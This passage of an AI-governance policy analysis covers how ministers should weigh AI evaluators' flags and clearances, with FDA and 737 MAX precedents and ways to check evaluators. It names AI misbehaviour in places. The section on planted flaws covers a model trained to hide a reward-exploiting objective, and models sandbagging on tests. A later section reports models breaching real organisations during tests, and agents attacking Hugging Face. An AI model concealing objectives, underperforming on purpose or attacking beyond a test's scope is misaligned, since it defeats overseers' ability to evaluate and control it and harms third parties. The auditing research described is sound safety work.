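Departing from the findings without such evidence raises the total cost. If the minister follows the evaluator on all 1,000 models, she holds back 90 safe ones and releases 20 dangerous ones, at a total cost of 490C. If she overrules half the flags at random, she releases 45 more safe models but also 40 more dangerous ones, and the cost rises to 1,245C. If she instead blocks half the cleared models at random, the cost is 695C, still higher than if she had followed the evaluator.

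These figures support giving warnings more weight than clearances, but this result depends on the assumptions, which the table varies one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of danger after a flag | Evidence needed to release anyway | Chance of danger after a clean result | Evidence needed to block anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 47% | 18 to 1 for safety | 2.4% | 2 to 1 for danger |
| Sensitivity is 50% | 36% | 11 to 1 for safety | 5.8% | None |
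| L = C | 47% | None | 2.4% | 40 to 1 for danger |
| Only 1% of such models are dangerous | 7.5% | 1.6 to 1 for safety | 0.2% | 22 to 1 for danger |

If the test catches only half of dangerous models, a model with a clean result still has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 4.8% cut-off for release. A clean result justifies release only if the test catches at least about 60% of dangerous models. A minister who receives a clean result therefore needs to know what share of dangerous models the test misses, though this is hard to measure.

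If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%, and she should release Heron even after a flag. Anyone who wants warnings to bind officials is therefore assuming that a bad release does more harm than a needless delay. That is reasonable for a model that could help attack power stations, but less so for one whose worst likely use is writing spam.

If dangerous models are rare, as in the last row, most flags are false alarms, so fairly weak evidence of safety is enough to justify releasing a flagged model, while blocking a cleared model takes strong evidence of danger. This is awkward for people who favour caution. But nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, and the share probably rises as models become more capable. Officials who disagree about departing from the findings may be disagreeing about that share. If so, they should state their estimates.

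### Evidence that the evaluators have not counted

Suppose Heron's developer sends the minister three studies of its filters, each favouring safety by 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get 27 to 1, which is enough to release the model despite the flag. But if all three are based on the same round of attacks on the filters, their combined ratio is still only about 3 to 1, and the chance of danger is still 23%. If the evaluator had already taken that round into account when it flagged Heron, the studies give her no new evidence.

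The same mistake can lead an official to block a safe model. An analyst in the department might read a clean report, find an alarming log in it and decide that such a log is three times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. That would raise the chance of danger from 2.4% to 6.9%, and the minister would block Heron. But the evaluators had already seen the log when they cleared the model, so unless the analyst noticed something they missed, she has counted it twice.

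A new test is also easy to overrate, such as the outside team's 60 failed attempts to get attack code past Heron's filters. If faulty filters would let through 5% of such attempts, all 60 would fail only about 4.6% of the time, so the result would favour safety by about 22 to 1, enough to overcome the flag. If they would let through only 2%, the ratio would drop to about 3 to 1.

The team also never tried splitting requests. If there is an even chance that any fault in the filters is one that only split requests would expose, then 60 failed attempts are at most twice as likely with sound filters as with faulty ones. A short test of split requests might help more than another thousand attempts of the same type, which would not raise that limit.

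A retest by a second evaluator is worth more if its errors are independent of the first one's. If one evaluator flags Heron and an equally accurate one clears it, the chance of danger is about 16%, whichever reported first, and the minister should hold the model back. A clean result from a third evaluator would lower the chance to 4.2%, just low enough for release. Evaluators who share testing software may share its errors, so in practice she might need more evidence than that. But she rarely has to make a final decision on the first day. The loss from holding Heron for two weeks while someone repeats the test is far smaller than C, and waiting will often be better than following the flag or overruling it at once.

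The June decision on Anthropic's Fable shows how much the quality of new evidence matters. If CAISI had already cleared Fable's safeguards, Lutnick would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1 to justify blocking it, on the first set of numbers above. Amazon's bypass, though it looks like more than enough, would fall short if other models could write the same demonstration, as Anthropic reported. A tester would then be about as likely to find such a bypass in a safe model as in a dangerous one, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The officials' reply about Mythos's greater abilities is an argument for a larger L, and it would have been easier to assess if they had made that argument openly.

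### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

Regulators' departures from expert advice have been recorded for medicines, but AI has no comparable records. The FDA consults committees of outside experts on some new drugs and can ignore their votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 271 of the meetings were about first approvals of products.

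The FDA departed from 22% of the recommendations. In three-quarters of those cases, the committee had voted in favour and the FDA was more restrictive. It departed more often when the committee was divided, which makes sense because a narrow vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found no association between departures and media coverage, statements by members of the public or the advisers' conflicts of interest.

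A later study seems to contradict this. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with them, or 88%. When the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, the FDA was usually the more permissive one. It eventually approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported, but also a third of those they opposed.

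Most of the contradiction comes from how long the researchers waited before counting approvals. One year after the votes, the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs that committees supported and had approved 8 of the 66 that they opposed. It looked stricter than its advisers, as it had in the earlier study, which also stopped counting after a year. By November 2022, only 5 supported drugs lacked approval and 20 opposed drugs had it, excluding votes that a later vote replaced.

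Many of those 20 may not be real departures, because the company may have produced new evidence after the vote. Half of the FDA's approvals after a negative vote came more than 700 days later. The agency asked the committee to vote again on only eight drugs, six of which the committee had first rejected, and all eight won the second vote and were then approved. These experts often changed their minds when asked again, so an official with new evidence should show it to the evaluators before overruling them.

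In two clearer cases, advisers wanted the FDA to wait for trial results before approving the drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the agency approved both without waiting.

Neither study tested whether the FDA or its committees made better decisions. A high rate of agreement may mean that the advisers persuaded the agency, but Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted its decision, or that the agency may have arranged the meeting to get the answer it wanted. The rate also leaves out questions the FDA never put to a committee, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. A researcher said in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that the agency had since convened ad hoc committees with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. An AI regulator could likewise follow its evaluators every time by consulting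 them only when it expected to agree.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 after an independent analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, describes how the FDA and Biogen then formed a working group to re-examine the data, and how one of the two trials now appeared to show a benefit.

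In November 2020 the FDA put the drug to its advisory committee. None of the 11 members recommended approval, because they did not accept the one successful trial as the main evidence. The agency's statisticians also worried that the data were inconsistent. In April 2021 an internal council responded unfavourably to ordinary approval.

The FDA then considered the drug under its accelerated procedure, which requires a company to show only that a drug has an effect "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit to patients, rather than the benefit itself. The agency decided that removing plaque was such an effect and approved the drug on 7 June 2021, after about three weeks of review on the new basis. Because it never asked the committee about accelerated approval, it did not, in a narrow sense, contradict the committee's answer. But outside experts objected that the agency had not previously indicated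 that it would accept plaque removal as a substitute for a benefit to patients.

Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, who also co-wrote the 2023 study of advisory committees, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA had approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages. The agency narrowed the label a month later. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to offer or pay for the drug, which at first cost $56,000 a year, and Biogen earned $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and Biogen shut down most of its sales operation.

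The FDA has defended its decision, telling ABC News that the approval rested on its "scientific evaluation of the data" (Good Morning America). It told Fortune (2022) that its job requires frequent contact with companies. The congressional staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The agency's internal review found the early contacts appropriate but more extensive than usual. It also concluded that the FDA should not have written a joint briefing paper with Biogen for the committee while its own offices disagreed.

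Later evidence gives the FDA some support. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that removes plaque, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. This makes the agency's theory about plaque more plausible, but it doesn't show that aducanumab works, and the FDA did not have the result in 2021. The agency gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish a trial that would show whether aducanumab works.

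Whatever that trial might have found, the FDA handled the departure badly. It switched to a lower standard of proof and so in effect accepted a higher chance of approving a useless drug, which it may do if the law allows. But whether plaque predicts a benefit is a scientific question that the committee was qualified to answer. A minister would make the same mistake by rejecting a finding that Heron was dangerous and then approving it as a limited "research release" that the evaluators had never considered.

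### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration relied too much on other people's findings when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The agency lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that the company's designs comply with its rules. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down in certain conditions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not give the FAA the result, and no rule required it to. In 2016, a Boeing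 employee who acted for the FAA raised concerns about MCAS inside the company but did not pass them on to the agency.

Democratic staff wrote that report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But other investigators reached similar conclusions about the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the process did not ensure that the Boeing staff acting for the FAA were independent enough.

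An international panel of aviation authorities, chaired by a former head of the US accident investigation board, also reviewed the certification. It found that the FAA's involvement was "limited" and saw signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing the agency's work (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019). *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), the panel's report, warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. It suggested that poor communication may have been one reason nobody dealt with the risks when Boeing changed MCAS from a fairly harmless system into a much more aggressive one.

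An evaluator that detects 80% of dangerous models but doesn't report three in every eight of those it detects has a real sensitivity of only 50%. On the earlier numbers, its clean results no longer justify release. The decision-maker can't see this from the reports, because a clean result from such an evaluator looks the same as one from an honest evaluator.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical staff at Boeing's request on other safety questions, so the case does not show that officials should trust their own judgement over experts'. The FAA's mistake was to rely on employees of the company whose plane it was certifying, without enough specialists of its own to check their work. The panel also noted that the certification system had produced an excellent safety record over many years, so delegation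 can work for a long time before anyone discovers its weakness.

### When nobody sees the outcome

These cases suggest some warning signs for decisions on AI releases, such as an official who changes the question after an unwelcome answer, or an evaluator whose employer profits from a favorable result. An official can look for both before a release.

We cannot tell from these cases how often departures from AI findings would succeed. Aducanumab and the 737 MAX are well known because they went badly, and a departure that prevented a mistake would have attracted less attention. The FDA's advisers also usually vote on whether to approve a drug or whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so their votes combine science with views about acceptable risk. An AI evaluator that reports only what a model can do leaves the judgment about acceptable risk to the minister, so the minister might have good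 reason to depart from the evaluator's findings more or less often than the FDA departs from its advisers' votes.

The bigger difference is what regulators can learn afterwards. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and after a plane crash investigators can recover the flight recorders. Even when regulators can see the outcome, they may be slow to revise a finding. The first 737 MAX crash gave the FAA evidence about MCAS that did not depend on Boeing's assessments, but the agency responded by instructing pilots how to deal with the fault. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

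Officials who release a flagged AI model will often see no evidence of whether it was dangerous. Attackers may use the model without anyone tracing the attack back to it. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten causes a visible disaster within a year of release. An official who released ten flagged models, each with a 47% chance of being dangerous, would have about a 62% chance of seeing no disaster that year. The official might reasonably feel vindicated and overrule the next flag more readily.

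A year without incident is only weak evidence that a model is safe. All safe models get through their first year without one, but so do nine in ten dangerous models, so a quiet year lowers the chance that a flagged model is dangerous only from 47% to about 44%. If the minister released Heron against a warning and nothing happened for a year, she would still need almost as much evidence as before to show that she had been right.

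## How evaluators' competence and independence are checked

The calculations for Heron assumed that the evaluator's test flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Nobody has established such rates for the bodies that test frontier models. Governments mostly check evaluators' qualifications, finances and procedures. These checks keep out plainly unsuitable people, but a regulator learns much more by giving an evaluator a problem whose answer the regulator already knows.

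### Credentials and conflict-of-interest rules

Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, members of the scientific panel must have expertise in AI, be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work accurately and objectively. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 gives them renewable terms of 24 months. Short terms let the Commission replace members whose knowledge has fallen behind the field, but they also give members who want a second term a reason to avoid alerts the Commission would not welcome.

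The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets criteria for the outside evaluators they hire. These evaluators need significant expertise in the subject and experience in testing models, and they must keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. For evaluation teams in general, the Code suggests signs of competence such as a doctorate, having designed a widely used test, or three years of relevant work. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one that is already safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Because the developer does the searching, it has considerable influence over who counts as qualified.

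Credentials are a weaker guide to accuracy than most people expect. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked scientists in several fields questions with known answers. The scientists expected colleagues with more experience and higher standing to do better, but status predicted performance poorly. Heron's minister should still require anyone who tests for biological weapons to know biology. But she has little reason to choose among people who meet that standard by their experience or standing.

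### Licences and registers

A licence gives the state continuing leverage over an evaluator because the state can revoke it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation applying for an IVO licence would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's technical qualifications. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on licences, but the bill does not require applicants to show that their methods work on a model with known flaws.

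The grounds for revoking a licence come closer to testing performance. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The rule is fair, but the regulator may learn that a verified model was unsafe only after it has hurt somebody. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which could reveal the problem sooner.

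The bill would also remove one of the usual checks on careless professionals by barring people harmed in a catastrophe from suing a licensed IVO for negligence. They could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The best argument for this immunity is that capable evaluators might otherwise stay out of the market, because a catastrophe could cost billions and few small testing companies could pay that or insure against it. A cap on damages would deal with that problem and still give evaluators a financial reason to be careful.

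California has enacted a milder scheme. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff and conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. No developer has to hire an IVO, and an IVO's favourable assessment of a model does not count as the state's endorsement. Working groups that help to set the standards must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, and their rivalry may stop one company from writing rules to suit itself, but all the companies might prefer an easy test.

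A companion law is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of whether AI controls comply with state law must register first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final law does not mention that ban. An auditor who hopes to join the company next year has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating a job there.

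According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce said at a hearing on AB 1405 that the bill was premature because no objective standards existed for judging an AI auditor's quality. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its objection was reasonable. Registration can show that an auditor exists and has filed its forms, but it could make a poor auditor look better if customers take it as proof of skill.

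Illinois will require audits without first licensing the auditors. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must have appropriate expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could do both well without being able to judge whether Heron can attack a power station. The White House Accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of this month, and those auditors will start work before any of these state checks begins.

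### Accreditation

In older fields of testing, an accreditation body visits a laboratory and checks its work against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors examine whether the laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and premises, and validated methods, and whether it reports the uncertainty of its results. They also expect it to compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as companies that inspect lifts, whose work depends more on professional judgement. It sorts them by independence. The most independent type has no link to the parties involved, while other types may belong to a company whose products they inspect.

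An AI institute could use both standards. ISO/IEC 17025 suits tests, such as counting successful attacks in 20 runs, and ISO/IEC 17020 suits professional judgments, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Either would push evaluators to keep better records and separate testing from sales.

AI testing most needs a known reference to test against, and neither standard provides one. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can practise on a sample with a known amount of lead, but AI evaluators have no agreed reference model with a known degree of danger. An assessor might confirm that the evaluator followed its written method for testing Heron without learning whether a better tester would have found twice as many successful attacks. Accreditation also usually covers listed methods, and AI testers change theirs every few months. Accreditation bodies can grant a flexible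 scope that lets a laboratory revise its methods without a new visit each time, but the assessors then have to trust the laboratory's own validation of the revised methods.

### Planted flaws

A regulator can make its own reference models by having someone plant a flaw in a model, and then ask evaluators to find it. Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

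Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. The training data also contained documents about the reward models' biases, a clue that evaluators might not have when a flaw is unintended.

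Later exercises gave more mixed results. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on AI agents it had built for this kind of auditing. One agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the results of many parallel investigations. Another agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In December 2025, UK AISI researchers and colleagues published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, about models that deliberately do badly on tests. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. This gives officials another reason to treat an evaluation that finds no problems as weak evidence.

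Planted flaws can also test how well an evaluator draws out a model's abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They found that training the model on a few good examples was often enough to bring out the ability without the password. To check whether an evaluator tries hard enough, a regulator could give it such a model and see how much of the locked ability the evaluator recovers.

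The number of planted flaws matters as much as the score. Suppose a regulator gives Heron's evaluator ten flawed models and it detects eight. The exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 44% to 97%. On the earlier figures, a clean result justified release only if sensitivity was at least about 60%, so the regulator still would not know whether she could rely on one. If the evaluator detected 24 of 30 flawed models, the same 80% score would give an interval of about 61% to 92%. The lower end is just above 60%, so she could rely on a clean result.

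The regulator also needs to include sound models, because an evaluator could find every flaw by flagging everything. If the evaluator correctly cleared nine out of ten sound models, the interval for its specificity would be about 55% to 99.7%. Preparing dozens of models is expensive, though making small changes to one base model would reduce the cost. Ideally, the evaluator would not know which of its assignments were tests. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover government testers had got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, even though the screeners were trained and had official procedures. The testers knew the system's weaknesses, but a determined attacker might know them too.

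An evaluator can score well on planted flaws and still miss real ones. The people who plant flaws can use only those they have thought of, and they may choose ones that are easy to build and therefore easy to find. An evaluator could also practise on old examples until it recognised the planters' style. The regulator should change the planters from time to time and never let an evaluator's own clients plant the flaws.

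### Scoring forecasts with Cooke's method

An evaluator also makes predictions, such as how often a new model will succeed in an attack. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out his method for weighting experts by how well they predict in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Researchers have since used it on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

Each expert answers a set of "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the true answer lies below them. These figures create four bands. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is:

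C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share expected to fall there. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could get a good calibration score by always giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also rewards precision. The information score, averaged over the questions, is:

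I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of all plausible answers that lies in band i. The expert's weight is C × I if C is above a chosen cut-off, and zero otherwise.

Suppose three evaluators predict how often various models will succeed on 20 hacking tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same figures every time, with a middle estimate of 40%. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Evaluator | Low and high figures | True answers in each band (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
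|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 30% to 50% | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 80% |
| Beth | 10% to 70% | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 20% |
| Carl | 38% to 42% | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.58 | 0% |

Carl sounds the most precise, but 8 of the 20 answers fell outside his ranges, when only about two should have. He would get only about 1% of the weight even without the cut-off. Beth is perfectly calibrated, but her ranges are too vague to help much. A minister who wanted a forecast for Heron would combine Amir's and Beth's ranges, giving Amir's four times the weight.

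Critics, including the decision analyst Robert Clemen in 2008, have asked whether weights based on seed questions work on other questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with an analysis of 33 expert panels. They set the weights using some of the seed questions, checked them on the rest, and found that performance-based weights usually did better than equal ones.

The method suits AI in one respect, because new models arrive so often that evaluators could collect 20 scored predictions within a few months. UK AISI's wrong forecast about Zero Energy would then be one entry in a longer record. But someone other than the forecaster would have to run the tests, since an evaluator who had predicted a low score could make the prediction come true by stopping the test early. Good forecasts of test scores also don't show that an evaluator can judge what those scores mean for real power stations.

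### Tests that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Irregular, a contractor that specialises in testing AI models' hacking abilities, ran some of the misconfigured tests.

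Hiring a specialist contractor to build the test did not prevent the model from breaking into real companies' networks. A contractor that builds a test is responsible for keeping it away from real companies, but a developer that supplies a model capable of breaking into networks should also check the test before it starts and watch the model while it runs. A contract can divide the cost of a breach between the contractor and the developer, but the companies that were broken into had not agreed to the test or the contract. A score from such a test is also hard to interpret, because the model was not attacking the intended network.

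In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt was prudent, but it meant that mistakes in some tests delayed other evaluators' work.

Accreditation might have helped here. ISO/IEC 17025 assessors examine a laboratory's premises and working conditions, and for a cyber test they should ask for proof that the network is isolated. California's agency could suspend an IVO for a lapse in cybersecurity. A better rule would require a second person to confirm the isolation before every test of a dangerous model, as surgical teams confirm a patient's identity before operating. Even UK AISI, a well-funded government institute, tightened its own controls after models acted against real people during its tests.

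### Who pays the evaluator

SB 813 lets an IVO take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But an IVO with one large client could still lose next year's contract over a harsh report. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, has warned about capture, which could happen this way without anyone breaking a rule.

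An experiment on pollution auditing suggests a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Repeating a month-long evaluation of a frontier model would also be much harder than measuring a chimney's smoke again.

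An AI regulator could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose an IVO for each of them. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the developer hire the IVO, although the Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent IVOs are.

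Free resources can also make evaluators dependent on developers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, provided the credits for free. METR also used a model from the same family as those agents. It still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the free credits do not seem to have kept it quiet. But the next investigator may be less principled, and an evaluator who needs a developer's model to analyse that developer's mistakes should have some of the results checked with a different model.

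Government funding avoids dependence on developers, but CAISI gets little of it. Transformer put CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan. An investigation on the scale of METR's would use nearly 3% of that on computing alone. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It can afford more runs, longer tests and rechecks of strange results, though this does not prove that its findings are better.

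The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Some members of Congress wanted more, but a procedural rule capped the amount. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the increase would let the centre do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

### Who grants access and who can dismiss

The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs less dependent on developers' goodwill by giving them a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. They would have to describe any serious limit on their access in the report. But nothing in the Act's section on IVOs would stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose report it disliked. The Under Secretary's regulations could at least require the developer to give its reasons, and let the departing IVO respond.

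Governments can dismiss evaluators as well. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. An administration could reasonably worry about a developer's former employee overseeing tests of that developer's models, but the usual remedy is recusal from decisions about the company rather than dismissal. Burns's successor might conclude that a finding in favour of a company the White House dislikes could get them fired.

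Congress could protect CAISI by writing its duties into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself protect the director. A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would give the director more protection. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to another department because the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote growth. But the Energy Department and the Department of War have goals of their own, and moving the centre would not stop a president from removing the director.

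UK AISI is also close to the government it advises. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. These links probably help its findings reach people who can act on them. They also give the institute's leaders a reason to avoid embarrassing a prime minister who is promoting a particular AI policy.

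### Separating the tester from the threshold

Under the executive order, the NSA both helps set the threshold for a covered model and determines which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. The other agencies may not provide a strong check either. CISA, which helps design the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center.

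Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and because the agreements restrict outside work, AI developers do not control their income. A centre would report whether a model was above the threshold, below it or "undetermined". The NSA Director would still make the final decision, but would have the centre's written findings to consider. The "undetermined" category is a good idea because a tester with too little evidence can use it instead of issuing what looks like a clearance.

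The fuller version of the memo, in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), gives a rough cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At that volume, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million after the first year. The work would need an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the total that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres.

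Even the lowest first-year figure is twice CAISI's present funding, so one might ask why Congress should not give CAISI the money instead. Liu answers that people have long asked for a larger CAISI budget without getting it, and that the order keeps authority with national security agencies, and CAISI is not one. These reasons concern what is politically possible and do not show that the research centres would test models better.

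The centres are also less independent of government than of industry. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund them. Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a similar centre at the Commerce Department. It praises such centres for their objectivity, but also because a long partnership with one agency "ensures alignment with government priorities". That alignment might worry an official who wants an honest second opinion on the government's own threshold. Liu concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated, but argues that they would still improve on a system in which the agency that helps to set the standard also applies it. She is probably right, especially if the centre sent its findings to a congressional committee and the NSA at the same time.

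### Too few people without ties

The main practical objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude many of the best evaluators. People usually learn to test frontier models by working on them, and many of the people who can test them work for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. People often move in the other direction too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, urges the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models. By the time it came out in November, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

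If Congress required every IVO to employ only people who had never worked for a developer, there might be too few IVOs to assess the companies the law covers. Training a good tester takes time. Many people want to work on AI safety, and more than 3,700 applied for the Federation of American Scientists' policy fellowships this year, but an interest in policy doesn't qualify someone to attack a model's filters.

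A regulator can manage some ties to developers instead of banning them. A tester who left OpenAI last year could help to test Anthropic's models, or could build the tools for a test of OpenAI's model while somebody else judged the result. Banning testers from holding shares in a developer would exclude few skilled people, because they can sell the shares and keep their skills. Planted flaws are particularly useful for checking whether a tester's ties affect their work. If a tester who once worked for Heron's developer finds as many planted flaws in its disguised models as in other companies' models, the minister has better evidence of fairness than a declaration of interests could give her.
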